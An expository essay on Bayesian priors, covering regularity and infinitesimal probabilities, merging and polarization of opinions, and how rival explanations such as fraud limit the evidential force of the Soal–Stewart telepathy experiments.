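1. Someone tosses a fair coin once a second, forever. Let A be the event that every toss lands heads, and B the event that every toss from the second onwards lands heads.
2. A happens exactly when the first toss lands heads and B also happens. The tosses are independent, so P(A) = ½ × P(B).
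3. B is the same kind of event as A, an endless run of heads with a fair coin, and merely starts a second later. So P(A) = P(B).
4. It follows that P(A) = ½ × P(A). Only zero is equal to half of itself, so P(A) = 0.

Giving A an infinitesimal probability ε doesn't help, because half of ε is not ε. A therefore has probability zero even though it could happen, so regularity fails. To avoid this, a defender of regularity has to reject step 3 and hold that B is twice as probable as A.

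Williamson supported step 3 by imagining a second fair coin, whose first toss happens at the same time as the first coin's second toss. An endless run of heads with the second coin should be as probable as A, because the starting time makes no difference. It should also be as probable as B, because the two coins are tossed in the same way at the same times.

Howson (2016), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, replies that step 3 is a mistake. Probability theory represents an event as the set of outcomes in which it happens. The set for A contains only the sequence of heads forever, while the set for B also contains the sequence of a tail followed by heads forever. A set with one member cannot have the same structure as a set with two, so there is no reason for the probabilities to be equal. If each sequence has a probability of ε, A has probability ε and B has 2ε, as step 2 requires.

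Benci and colleagues offer a different diagnosis. We can model the tosses by starting the count at the first toss or at the second. The probability of A in the first model equals the probability of B in the second, but Williamson's argument requires A and B to have equal probabilities within a single model, and they do not.

In *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability*, Parker answers that Williamson was talking about coins, not sets. B doesn't involve the first toss, so describing it as "heads then all heads, or tails then all heads" is like describing winning the lottery as "winning and having tuna for lunch, or winning and not having tuna for lunch". Parker also argues for step 3. If the laws of physics are the same at all times and places, and if those laws and the local conditions determine the chance of an event, two runs of tosses that differ only in when they start must have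 the same chance of coming up all heads. Switching between models doesn't help, because any model that gives the two runs different chances is inaccurate.

Parker's answer seems right as a reading of Williamson. Howson shows that probabilities violating step 3 are consistent, but Williamson accepted step 3 for a physical reason.

A related argument needs only one spin of the dial. Suppose the top of the dial is marked, and each further mark is one radian (about 57 degrees) anticlockwise from the last, continuing forever. No point is marked twice, because a full circle is 2π radians and π is irrational. Rotating the whole set anticlockwise by one radian moves each mark to the next one, so the rotated set is the original set without the top point. If the dial is perfectly symmetric, the two sets are equally probable, so the top point must have probability zero.

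A defender of regularity may say that the second set is naturally less probable because it is part of the first. The earlier paper *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* therefore uses cases in which the two sets don't overlap. Suppose the marks are numbered from zero and split into even and odd. Rotating the even marks by one radian gives the odd marks, and rotating the odd marks by one radian gives the even marks without the top point. Neither set overlaps with its rotated copy, but if both rotations preserve probability, the top point must again have probability zero.

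Parker claims only that a perfectly symmetric dial seems possible, not that any real dial is one, and regularity rules out that possibility. Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*, accepts that infinitesimal probabilities break such symmetries, but points out that the differences are infinitesimal, so no experiment could detect them. This is probably the best reply available to defenders of regularity, but if infinitesimal differences are too small to matter when they break a symmetry, it is harder to insist that the difference between ε and zero matters.

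### More possibilities than numbers

Hájek and the philosopher Alexander Pruss have a separate objection, which depends only on how many possibilities there are. Pruss's version, from 2013, takes any system of hyperreals and a collection of possible outcomes that has more members than the system has numbers. The axiom of choice lets us arrange these outcomes in a queue. For each outcome, consider the event that the actual outcome is somewhere ahead of it in the queue. As we move down the queue, each of these events includes all the earlier ones and more, so regularity requires it to have a higher probability than any of them. We would then need as many different probabilities as there are outcomes, which is more than the system has numbers. The same argument applies to any larger system of hyperreals if we choose a larger collection of outcomes.

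Regularity fails even when there are only as many outcomes as numbers, provided that every set of outcomes has a probability. This follows from a theorem Ernst Zermelo proved in 1904. Any rule that assigns a member of a collection to each set of its members must assign the same member to some set and to a larger set that contains it. A regular probability function can't do that, because it must give the larger set a higher probability. The simplest hyperreal systems have only as many numbers as a dial has points, so they are too small to give every set of points a regular probability.

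Hájek had said that Pruss's theorem "clinches the case" against regularity. Hofweber, in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*, accepts the theorem but not that conclusion. The argument assumes that we must choose the numbers before we know what we are measuring. Hofweber thinks we should look at the possibilities first, then choose a large enough number system, much as we count finite collections with whole numbers and use other numbers for infinite ones. There is always a hyperreal system large enough to give every possible event in a given collection a positive probability. These probabilities can also stay within an infinitesimal of any ordinary ones we started with. Benci and colleagues similarly avoid the problem by building their numbers from the collection of outcomes.

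This seems a good answer to the cardinality argument, but it doesn't answer Parker. According to Parker, Hofweber deals with the coin by denying that laws and local conditions determine chances, which is a lot to give up.

### Does regularity need a number?

In *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (2014), the philosopher Kenny Easwaran says he thinks defenders of regularity expect numerical probabilities to represent too much. He proposes describing a person's beliefs with a set of possibilities she has not ruled out, ordinary probabilities, and ordinary conditional probabilities that need not be ratios. The set shows that a spinner's needle might stop exactly at the top of the dial but can't stop somewhere off it, even though both have a probability of zero. Hyperreals make far more distinctions than anyone's beliefs do. For example, nothing about a dial determines whether each point should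 have a probability of ε or ε/2. Pruss (2018), in *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities*, discusses the objection that such choices are arbitrary, which Hájek had raised more tentatively.

A recent result puts pressure on views like Easwaran's. Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, proves that these four claims cannot all be true:

- Rational degrees of belief are ordinary (real) numbers.
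- A rational person is more confident of one event than another only when this follows from the relations between the events as sets, or from her degrees of belief, conditional or unconditional.
- If her conditional degree of belief in one event is higher than in another, supposing that one of the two happens, she is more confident of it.
- In a lottery over the whole numbers, there are two particular ways of ranking the events by probability, each of which some rational person could have.

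Easwaran's proposal is close to the first two claims. Thong argues only that the fourth is plausible, so one could respond that one of the two rankings is irrational. Someone who keeps the last three claims has to give up ordinary numbers, which would strengthen the case for hyperreals. Defenders of infinitesimals are still developing their theories too. Wenmackers (2024) points out that models with an infinitely long future typically give each possible future a prior of zero, even though one of them could happen.

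### Zeros that nobody has to accept

The psychologist can't defend her zero for telepathy by saying that everyone has zeros. The counting proof shows only that some points on a continuum must have a probability of zero. It gives no reason to assign zero to a whole region of the dial, such as the top quarter, and telepathy is more like a region than a point. A telepath guessing cards might be right slightly more often than chance or nearly every time. Each exact success rate can have a probability of zero while the whole range has a probability of one in a million. Telepathy and its denial are just two possibilities, so both can have a positive probability.

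Easwaran's defence of zeros doesn't justify the psychologist's zero prior for telepathy either. He argues that a zero is harmless if nobody could ever learn anything that should change it. This is plausible for an exact position on a dial, which no instrument could measure. But card-guessing experiments could produce results that would raise any ordinary positive prior for telepathy.

An infinitesimal prior would make her even harder to persuade than the earlier prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Her posterior for telepathy can't exceed her prior divided by the probability of the evidence. If the prior is infinitesimal and the probability of the evidence is any positive real number, the posterior is still infinitesimal.

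A single point on a continuum can be a serious hypothesis, for example that the chance of a sunrise is exactly 1. The earlier sunrise calculation gave this hypothesis a prior of zero because it spread probability evenly over all possible chances. We can avoid this by setting aside some probability for that point, say one in a million, and spreading the rest evenly. A million sunrises in a row are certain if the chance is exactly 1, and have a probability of 1 in 1,000,001 under the even spread. The Bayes factor is therefore about a million, which raises the probability of an exceptionless law to about one half.

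We can do the same for every hypothesis that can be written down. Written hypotheses are finite strings of symbols, so they form a countable list. For the *n*th hypothesis that could be true, we choose one possible world in which it is true and add 1/2ⁿ to that world's probability. The total is 1, and every hypothesis on the list has a positive probability, even if some of them overlap. We can then mix a small share of this distribution, say a millionth, into the prior we would otherwise have used. The resulting prior doesn't treat the dial as exactly fair, because "exactly at the top" is on the list and so has a positive probability.

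In *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, Pruss (2021) argues that ordinary probability can preserve "enough" regularity for the cases that come up in science, which don't include endless coin tosses or perfectly continuous spinners. So a prior of zero is always avoidable for hypotheses that someone can state, though the mathematics doesn't settle how large each positive prior should be.

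## Does shared evidence bring people with different priors to agree?

Mathematics doesn't settle how large each prior should be, so two sensible people may choose very different ones. On many ordinary questions, their posteriors still converge as shared evidence accumulates, and Bayesians often say that the priors "wash out". Edwards, Lindman and Savage gave this in 1963 as one reason why people call empirical research objective. But the posteriors may not converge if one person assigns a prior of zero to a hypothesis and the other does not, or if the two disagree about what the evidence means.

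### Two people watching a coin

QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates a sceptic and an optimist watching tosses of the same coin. Neither knows the coin's bias, which is its probability of landing heads. The sceptic initially gives heads a probability of 1/9 and the optimist 8/9, but both spread their priors over every bias between 0 and 1. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, the sceptic's probability of heads on the next toss is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 9) and the optimist's is (*k* + 8)/(*n* + 9). The gap is therefore 7/(*n* + 9), however the coin lands.

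In the simulation the true bias is 65%, and 600 tosses produce 386 heads. The forecasts for the next toss are then 63.5% and 64.7%, so the difference in priors has little effect on that forecast.

The sceptic and the optimist still disagree on other questions. At the start, they disagreed most about whether heads would come up more than half the time in the long run. The sceptic gave this a probability of 0.4% and the optimist 99.6%. After 600 tosses, they disagree most about whether the long-run share of heads will exceed about 64.1%. The sceptic gives this 38% and the optimist 62%, a gap of 23 points. The largest gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tosses, so bringing it below one point would take about 340,000 tosses.

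### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind. Suppose Ann and Ben see the same endless sequence of observations and both update by conditioning. If Ben assigns zero probability only to events to which Ann also assigns zero, then Ann is certain that their opinions about the whole future will eventually become and stay arbitrarily close.

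To put this precisely, let P and Q be Ann's and Ben's probabilities for events in the space of all infinite sequences of observations, and let Pₙ and Qₙ be their posteriors after *n* observations. The distance d(Pₙ, Qₙ) is the largest gap between Pₙ(A) and Qₙ(A) for any event A. The theorem is:

If Q(A) = 0 implies P(A) = 0 for every event A, then P(d(Pₙ, Qₙ) → 0) = 1.

The condition in the first half, *absolute continuity* of P with respect to Q, guarantees only that Ann is certain of merging. For Ben to be certain too, he must assign probability zero to every event to which Ann assigns probability zero. The sceptic and the optimist meet the condition in both directions because neither rules out any range of biases.

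Their forecasts merge on every question the observations could ever settle. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, distinguish this from "weak merging", which covers only the next observation. After 600 tosses, the sceptic and the optimist are about one point apart by the weak standard and 23 points apart by the strong one.

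Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, prove the theorem with bets, which makes the role of the zeros easy to see. Suppose Ann is sure that a coin's bias is 50% and Ben is sure that it is 60%. Ann agrees to pay Ben £9 for each head, and Ben agrees to pay Ann £11 for each tail. Ann expects to gain 0.5 × £11 − 0.5 × £9 = £1 per toss, and Ben expects to gain 0.6 × £9 − 0.4 × £11 = £1 per toss. By the law of large numbers, each is certain of averaging a £1 profit over an endless series of tosses, but they can't both profit because one's gain is the other's loss. "Ann profits on average" therefore has probability 1 for Ann and 0 for Ben.

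Any lasting disagreement allows a series of bets like this. If Ann thinks there is some chance that she and Ben will keep disagreeing by at least a fixed amount, she must give a positive probability to an event that he gives zero, which absolute continuity rules out.

### What one zero does

Suppose Ann spreads her prior evenly over all biases (long-run frequencies of heads) from 0 to 1, while Ben is sure that the coin doesn't favour tails and spreads his evenly from ½ to 1. Over many tosses, the coin lands heads 30% of the time. Ann's probability of heads on the next toss approaches 30%, but Ben's only falls towards 50%, because his posterior concentrates near ½, the lowest bias his prior allows. Ann approaches certainty that heads will come up less than half the time in the long run, while Ben still gives that a probability of zero.

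The Blackwell–Dubins theorem tells Ann nothing here, because she gives a positive probability to biases that Ben rules out. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, prove a more general result that does cover her case. They require only that Ben give a positive probability to any finite run of evidence that Ann thinks possible, which he does, since even a coin that favours heads can land tails a thousand times in a row. They then split Ann's probability function into two parts:

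P = δ × (a part absolutely continuous with respect to Q) + (1 − δ) × (a part living entirely on events that Q gives zero)

If the evidence eventually settles every question at issue, Ann must give probability δ to merging with Ben and 1 − δ to *polarizing*, where the distance between them goes to 1, its maximum. This leaves zero probability for anything in between, such as a distance that settles at 0.6 or never settles. In the coin example δ is ½, so Ann thinks they are equally likely to end up in complete agreement or at opposite extremes. Ben is certain that they will agree.

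The same arithmetic applies to the psychologist who gives telepathy a prior of zero and the colleague who gives it one in a million. If they agree about everything else, and the evidence would eventually settle the matter, the colleague should think the chance that they will polarize is exactly one in a million. So the less likely you think a hypothesis is, the less you need to worry that someone else gives it a prior of zero. But if telepathy is real, the two will still polarize.

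For a short list of hypotheses, absolute continuity requires only that both people give each one a positive prior, but for endless sequences, such as coin tosses, it requires far more. Miller and Sanchirico point out that a prior treating every toss as an independent 50–50 event is highly opinionated, though it looks open-minded because it spreads its probability evenly over all sequences. It gives zero probability to every long-run share of heads except ½. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, report a proof by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer that merging requires absolute continuity.

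Nielsen and Stewart think rationality does not require people to agree on which propositions have probability zero. Such a rule would have to name a probability function and require everyone to assign zero wherever it does, but in large spaces every function assigns zero to something that another does not. Earman once suggested that shared decisions about zeros help to define a scientific community. If so, scientists eventually agree partly because of whom we count as a scientist.

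People who know each other's priors have a more practical option, which is to give each other's views a little probability. Suppose Ann is sure the chance is 50% and Ben is sure it is 60%. If each moves a millionth of their probability to the other's view, both priors become mixtures of the same two probability functions. They then give zero to the same events, so both can expect their opinions to merge. This is close to what Cromwell asked of the ministers, and it barely changes their probabilities, but it can't help with a hypothesis that neither of them has thought of.

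### A zero in the wrong place for everyone

Two people who give the same hypothesis a prior of zero may never agree, even though the theorem applies to them in full. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. The paper bounds the risk of an AI system's actions by updating over theories of the world, and its bounds require the true theory to have a positive prior. To show why, it describes a fair coin and a prior split equally between two theories, that the coin is biased towards heads by some amount or towards tails by the same amount, so a fair coin has a prior of zero.

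Let the two candidates be 60% and 40%. Each head is 1.5 times as probable under the first as under the second, and each tail the reverse, so:

log odds of 60% against 40% = (heads − tails) × log 1.5

With a fair coin, the lead of heads over tails is a random walk, equally likely to go up or down by one at each toss. After 100 tosses its standard deviation is 10, and a lead of 10 gives odds of 58 to 1. After 10,000 tosses the standard deviation is 100, and a lead of 100 gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1, so the observer becomes almost certain of a falsehood. But the walk also returns to zero infinitely often, and sometimes it then goes as far the other way. With probability 1, the posterior for the 60% coin keeps coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 and never converges.

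Suppose Ann now starts at 50% for the 60% coin and Ben at 90%. The evidence multiplies both their odds by the same factor, so Ben's odds are always nine times Ann's. Whenever heads and tails are level, which happens infinitely often, Ann returns to 50% and Ben to 90%. They agree about which events have probability zero, so each is certain that their beliefs will merge. Their beliefs never merge, because the fair coin's long-run share of heads is exactly one half, an outcome to which both gave probability zero.

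This endless wavering happens only when the two candidates are equally close to the truth. Suppose the candidates are 60% and 45%, and the coin is again fair. Each toss now moves the log odds (in base 2) towards 45% by 0.022 on average, because 45% is closer to the truth. After 10,000 tosses the expected total is about 222, with a standard deviation of about 44. That is as much evidence as 222 of the 2-to-1 tests described earlier would give if they all favoured 45%, even though 45% is false. Ann and Ben will eventually agree on 45% whatever positive priors they gave the two candidates.

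In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved the general result that when the truth is missing from the candidates, the posterior concentrates on whichever of them are closest to it. "Closest" means having the smallest *relative entropy*, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the truth's probability for an observation and the candidate's. For the fair coin this is 0.0072 per toss for the 45% candidate and 0.0294 for the 60% one, and the difference is the 0.022 above. In Bengio's example the two candidates tie, so the posterior doesn't settle on either. When one candidate is closest, opinions merge and confidence rises just as they would if the truth were among the candidates, so agreement between Bayesians is not by itself a sign that they have found the truth.

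If Ann had given the fair coin even a one-in-a-million prior, it would normally have overtaken both the 60% and 40% candidates within about 2,000 tosses. Bengio and colleagues also prove that, with at least 99% probability, the posterior of the true theory never falls below a hundredth of its prior. Misleading early data are therefore very unlikely to push a true theory that starts at one in a million below one in a hundred million.

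### Converge or lose money

Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, drops the assumption about shared zeros and asks instead what happens when a gambler bets against two forecasters. The forecasters announce probabilities for the whole future and revise them however they like after each observation. The gambler starts with £1 against each and bets at the odds they announce. Vovk gives a strategy for the gambler that guarantees that the forecasts converge or that the gambler's money against at least one forecaster grows without limit, which discredits that forecaster's odds.

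A coin shows how the strategy works. Let one forecaster always say 50% for heads and the other always 60%. The gambler leans towards heads against the first and towards tails against the second, with stakes that change the money as follows:

| Toss | Money against the 50% forecaster | Money against the 60% forecaster | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | × 1.101 | × 0.918 | × 1.0102 |
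| Tails | × 0.899 | × 1.124 | × 1.0102 |

Each column of bets is fair at that forecaster's odds, but the product of the gambler's two sums of money grows by 1% whichever way the coin lands. After 1,000 tosses the product is about 26,000, so the gambler has at least £160 from betting against one of the forecasters. This holds however the coin behaves. If it is biased 55% towards heads, both forecasters may lose heavily.

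The gambler can't detect a mistake that both forecasters make. Vovk also concedes that the result is "merely asymptotic", with no estimate of how long convergence or ruin will take when the forecasts concern the whole future.

### Certain of succeeding

In the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, the probability of merging is Ann's own. A related theorem makes each Bayesian certain that her posteriors will approach the truth about every question that the observations eventually settle. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, sees this as a defect. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

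Belot's case is a reasoner who sees an endless string of zeros and ones, one symbol at a time, and has to judge whether it has a certain property, such as being constant from some point onwards. Any finite stretch is compatible with either answer. Call the reasoner open-minded if, whatever she has seen so far, some continuation would take her probability for "eventually constant" to at least one half and another would take it below. An adversary can then mislead her without end:

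1. Show zeros until her probability reaches one half.
2. Show an irregular mixture until it falls below one half.
3. Repeat for ever.

The full string is not eventually constant, but the reasoner changes her mind infinitely often about whether it is. Belot proves that such strings are typical for an open-minded reasoner, meaning that the exceptions form a negligible set by a standard topological definition. A reasoner who isn't open-minded also fails, because at some point she settles permanently on one answer while both are still possible. Belot accepts that no method does better. He objects that a Bayesian must give probability zero to the strings on which she fails, so she isn't allowed to admit any chance of failure on a problem designed to produce it.

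Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that the argument has no force against Bayesians who reject countable additivity, which the convergence theorems need. Such a Bayesian could give probability ½ to an endless sequence of fair coin tosses, recorded as 0s and 1s, and ½ to a sequence that is fair up to toss *N* and all 1s after it, where *N* comes from a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. Without countable additivity, every number in the lottery can have probability zero. The probability that the change has happened within any finite number of tosses is then also zero, so the evidence favours neither hypothesis, the posterior stays at ½, and she knows in advance that she will never learn which hypothesis is true.

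So humility is consistent, but this version is unattractive because her probability would still be ½ after a million ones in a row. Weatherson (2016), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, argues instead that Belot's argument counts against precise probabilities but doesn't extend neatly to people with imprecise beliefs.

Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, gives what seems the better answer by reading the theorems as claims about a large but finite number of observations. At any finite stage, a Bayesian can be as modest as her evidence warrants. If she is 90% sure that the string is eventually constant, she gives a 10% probability to being wrong. The certainty that troubles Belot concerns only the end of an infinite process, which nobody reaches. But this answer also makes the theorems much less reassuring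 to people who disagree now.

### Agreeing about the data but not the cause

So far, Ann and Ben have agreed about how probable each result is under each hypothesis. Suppose instead that a coin comes from one of two mints. Ann believes that the north mint makes coins that land heads 60% of the time and the south mint makes coins that land heads 40% of the time. Ben believes the reverse. If the coin keeps landing heads 60% of the time, both will come to forecast a 60% chance of heads on every future toss, so their forecasts will merge as Blackwell and Dubins proved. But with more tosses, Ann will become more certain that the coin is from the north mint, and Ben that it is from the south.

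The condition fails once we include the mint among the events. Ann gives zero probability to "a southern coin that lands heads 60% of the time in the long run", and Ben is certain of it. The tosses alone can never correct either of them, though a visit to the mint might. Belot mentions a less serious case, in which the tosses reveal a coin's bias but not whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Any differences between people's priors for the denomination then remain in their posteriors.

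A finite amount of evidence can push two people's probabilities apart even if neither has a prior of zero. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 10% chance that the home team won last night's match, and Ben thinks 90%. A friend tosses a fair coin and offers a bet that pays if the coin shows heads and the team won, or if it shows tails and the team didn't. Ann and Ben both give the bet a 50% chance of paying. The coin lands heads, and Ann's probability drops to 10% while Ben's rises to 90%, although both updated correctly. Nielsen and Stewart adapt this example from work on imprecise probabilities, and prove that evidence pushes two people apart on a hypothesis exactly when the Bayes factor is below 1 for the one who finds it less probable and above 1 for the other. If they start with the same probability, either person's Bayes factor can be the one below 1. Here the Bayes factor is 1/9 for Ann and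 9 for Ben, because after heads the bet pays only if the team won, which Ann thinks is unlikely and Ben thinks is likely.

In a 1979 experiment by the psychologist Charles Lord and colleagues, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same conflicting studies of whether it deters crime, and each side became more convinced of its original view. Nielsen and Stewart's theorem proves that Bayesians who trust different studies can move apart in this way, contrary to Lee Ross and Craig Anderson's 1982 claim that no imaginable standard of good reasoning would permit it. But the theorem doesn't establish that Lord's subjects had good reasons for trusting the studies they did.

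## How do the priors of rival explanations decide the posterior?

How much a study should change its readers' beliefs depends on how probable they think it is that the study went wrong. That possibility is a hypothesis with its own prior and likelihood, and it competes with every other explanation of the result. When a result looks extraordinary, the prior for error or fraud can matter more than the result does.

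### Seventeen cards in a row

Suppose a laboratory reports that a man correctly named 17 cards in a row while an assistant looked at them in another room. Each card carries one of five symbols, so a guesser would do this about once in a trillion attempts. The psychologist's colleague gives telepathy a prior of one in a million and compares it with chance and with error or fraud. The likelihood under telepathy is 1, because a perfect telepath never misses. Error or fraud gets a prior of one in a thousand and a likelihood of 0.1, because most mistakes and tricks would not produce a perfect run.

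| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Posterior if the list omits error and fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telepathy | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.99% | 99.9999% |
| Chance | nearly 1 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 0.000001% | 0.0001% |
| Error or fraud | 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 99.0% | – |

The posterior probability of telepathy is about 1%. With the same cards and the same prior for telepathy, it would be above 99.999% if the colleague forgot about error and fraud, and about 91% if the colleague remembered them but trusted the laboratory enough to cut their prior to one in a million.

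The run is a trillion times as probable under telepathy as under chance, but only ten times as probable as under error or fraud. It therefore raises the odds of telepathy against error or fraud only from 1:1,000 to 1:100, however improbable the run is under chance. To reach 50% for telepathy, the colleague would need a prior for error or fraud of one in 100,000.

*Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, an online analysis of Carl Sagan's maxim, concludes that an extraordinary hypothesis can't have a posterior probability above 50% until the evidence has nearly ruled out every mundane explanation. More exactly, the extraordinary hypothesis's prior times its likelihood must exceed the sum of the same products for the mundane explanations.

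A court can make the opposite mistake and reject an ordinary explanation without asking how probable its rival is. In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons. XYZ Homework's *Statistical Inference for Everyone* describes how an expert witness squared the risk of one cot death in such a family, 1 in 8,543, to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring assumes that the deaths were independent, although brothers share genes and a home. Even a correct figure would not have shown that Clark was guilty, because mothers who murder two babies are also very rare. Suppose that double murders are ten times rarer than double cot deaths. Both would leave two dead children, so before any medical evidence the odds would be 10 to 1 that she was innocent. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2003.

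### Mrs Stewart's telepathy

In 1954 Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer in London, and his co-worker Frederick Bateman published the results of telepathy tests on a woman named Gloria Stewart. The physicist E. T. Jaynes analysed them in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory* (2003). She had a one in five chance of guessing each card, so guessing alone would give about 7,420 correct answers in 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of 77. Soal and Bateman reported 9,410 correct answers, which is 25.8 standard deviations higher.

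Jaynes compared chance with a telepathic ability that gives exactly her success rate, 25.36%. The reported scores are about 10¹³⁶ times as probable under that ability as under chance. Jaynes put his prior for telepathy at about one in ten billion, using a method suggested by the statistician I. J. Good. You imagine that telepathy and chance are the only possible explanations, and ask how strong a result would bring you to even odds. For Jaynes's prior, that would be about 14 correct cards in a row. With that prior, someone who considers only telepathy and chance should end up certain of telepathy to more than 100 decimal places.

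Jaynes was not convinced, because this calculation ignores what he calls "deception", a label that covers innocent mistakes as well as fraud. Someone might have kept the records carelessly. Mrs Stewart might have used a little mirror, or the experimenters might have left out her bad days or invented the whole thing. If such deceptions could produce the reported scores about as easily as telepathy could, chance becomes negligible and Bayes' rule reduces to:

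posterior odds of telepathy against deception = prior of telepathy / total prior of all deceptions

The formula no longer contains the 37,100 guesses. Jaynes could think of perhaps 100 deceptions, and judged each more probable than telepathy. Even if each were only as probable as telepathy, the posterior probability of telepathy would be just below 1%.

Mrs Stewart's scores make deception more probable than chance before they do the same for telepathy, because deception has the higher prior. At her success rate, every thousand guesses multiply the odds of either explanation against chance by about 4,700. If deception has a total prior of one in a thousand, it overtakes chance after roughly 820 guesses, and telepathy does so after roughly 2,700. Telepathy is still ten million times less probable than deception at that point, and more guesses of the same kind can't close that gap.

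Jaynes goes further, saying that sensational reports have "the opposite effect on our state of belief" from the one intended. His formula doesn't support this as a general rule. With the priors above, the probability of telepathy rises from one in ten billion to one in ten million, while deception goes from unlikely to almost certain. A reader made a similar objection in the comments on *converging and diverging views* (2009), a blog post that reproduces the next section of Jaynes's book. A claim lowers the probability of what it asserts only if people are more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true. For example, if a real telepath would have convinced several laboratories by now, a report from just one may count against telepathy.

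### Why the same report can drive people apart

Jaynes's next section points out that readers of a report learn only that someone says a carefully controlled experiment gave a certain result. What they can infer from the report depends on how far they trust that person.

Suppose a believer gives telepathy a prior of 1 in 100 and deception by this laboratory 1 in 10,000, while a sceptic gives telepathy Jaynes's prior of 1 in 10 billion and deception 1 in 1,000. Before reading the report, both are at least 98% sure that the scores will be due to chance. Afterwards, the believer is 99% sure of telepathy and the sceptic is almost certain of deception, though both have updated correctly.

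In Jaynes's example, a Mr N announces on television that a common drug is unsafe. XYZ Homework's textbook works through the example with three viewers. They agree that Mr N would certainly make the announcement if the drug were unsafe, but disagree about whether he would make it if the drug were safe.

| Viewer | Probability that the drug is safe, before | Probability that Mr N would call a safe drug unsafe | Probability that the drug is safe, after |
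|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| C | 90% | 99% | 90% |

A and C started out in complete agreement about the drug and are now 82 points apart because they disagree about Mr N. B and C have also moved slightly further apart. In *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, Jern, Chang and Kemp found through simulations that, among the Bayesian models they considered, the kind of polarization Nielsen and Stewart describe, in which each side becomes more certain, is relatively common.

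Jaynes thought scientists reach agreement quickly because they trust each other's reports, and that this trust was justified because only about one reported experiment in a decade turned out to be wrong. Psychology's many failed replications since then make that error rate look far too low. A reader who therefore raises the prior for error will give less weight to any single surprising result.

### Tests that fraud would also pass

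Suppose the man with the 17 cards repeats his result in the same laboratory. If an investigator cheated the first time, he can cheat the second time, so the new run has a likelihood of about 1 under both telepathy and fraud. The Bayes factor between them is 1, so telepathy stays at 1% however many times he repeats it.

If a second laboratory with its own staff and cards gets the same result, error or fraud can explain both results only if something went wrong in each laboratory independently. The probability of that is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Telepathy has a prior probability of 10⁻⁶, so its posterior probability rises to 99%. But if the first investigator supplied the cards for both laboratories, one person's cheating could explain both results, and the second would be worth no more than a repeat of the first.

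So the tests worth running are those that a cheat or a careless worker would fail. A hostile investigator could choose the cards, or an outsider could keep the original records. Jaynes learned this when he and his student Larry Bretthorst developed a Bayesian method for estimating frequencies in noisy signals. Jaynes thought people would have believed a 50% improvement in resolution at once, but the improvement was several orders of magnitude, and people at first found it easier to believe the two were charlatans. They won the doubters over by giving away the computer programs, so anyone could try the method on their own data.

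Jaynes also uses meteorites as an example. When the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace was young, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore. Laplace, who like Hume wrote about testimony for miracles, was among those who changed their minds after a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments for French scientists to study.

### What Soal had done

Soal's reputation made fraud seem unlikely. The Society for Psychical Research's *Dr Soal* announces a study of his career by the psychical researcher Donald West and the statistician Betty Markwick, who write that he had seemed "the embodiment of a respectable, cautious, scientific investigator". A reader who agreed might have given fraud a prior close to one in a million, the value that gave telepathy a posterior probability of 91%.

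West's Psi Encyclopedia article *Samuel George Soal* describes how Soal's evidence was discredited. Before Mrs Stewart, Soal had tested Basil Shackleton and sent handwritten copies of the score sheets to the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad. When a psychologist asked for an original in 1956, Soal said he had lost the records on a train. But Broad's copies survived, and in 1978 Markwick found that Soal had reused sequences of up to 25 digits in the supposedly random list of target cards. Sometimes he had inserted extra digits into a repeated sequence, and these almost always matched Shackleton's guesses.

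Markwick and West later went through the Stewart records. Most of the sheets were copies Soal had made in the 1950s. Some had crude imitations of the witnesses' signatures, and Bateman said his signature on one was a forgery. On the few originals, some target digits that scored hits differ in ink or alignment from the digits around them. Markwick thinks Soal swapped in false guess sheets and altered faint target digits to match. Gaither Pratt, the only other experimenter who tested Mrs Stewart, got chance results, though she had reportedly lost her powers long before.

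The surviving sheets from one series, with Mrs Stewart in Antwerp and the card-watchers in London, look genuine. They give telepathy little support, because she posted her guesses to Soal, who could have steamed the envelopes open and rearranged his pencilled target codes before Bateman saw them. Such clean records are about as likely under fraud as under telepathy.

The way Soal found his two star guessers was also suspicious. According to The Skeptic's *S.G. Soal*, he found them in results that had seemed completely negative, by scoring each guess against the card before or after its target. Someone who tries several ways of scoring and keeps the best will get high scores by chance more often than the usual calculation suggests.

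### How finely to divide the rivals

People who don't know which priors to use often make them all equal. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) notes that researchers comparing two hypotheses often do this, or report only the Bayes factor, to avoid choosing priors. With more than two hypotheses, the posteriors from equal priors depend on how the researchers divide the possibilities into hypotheses.

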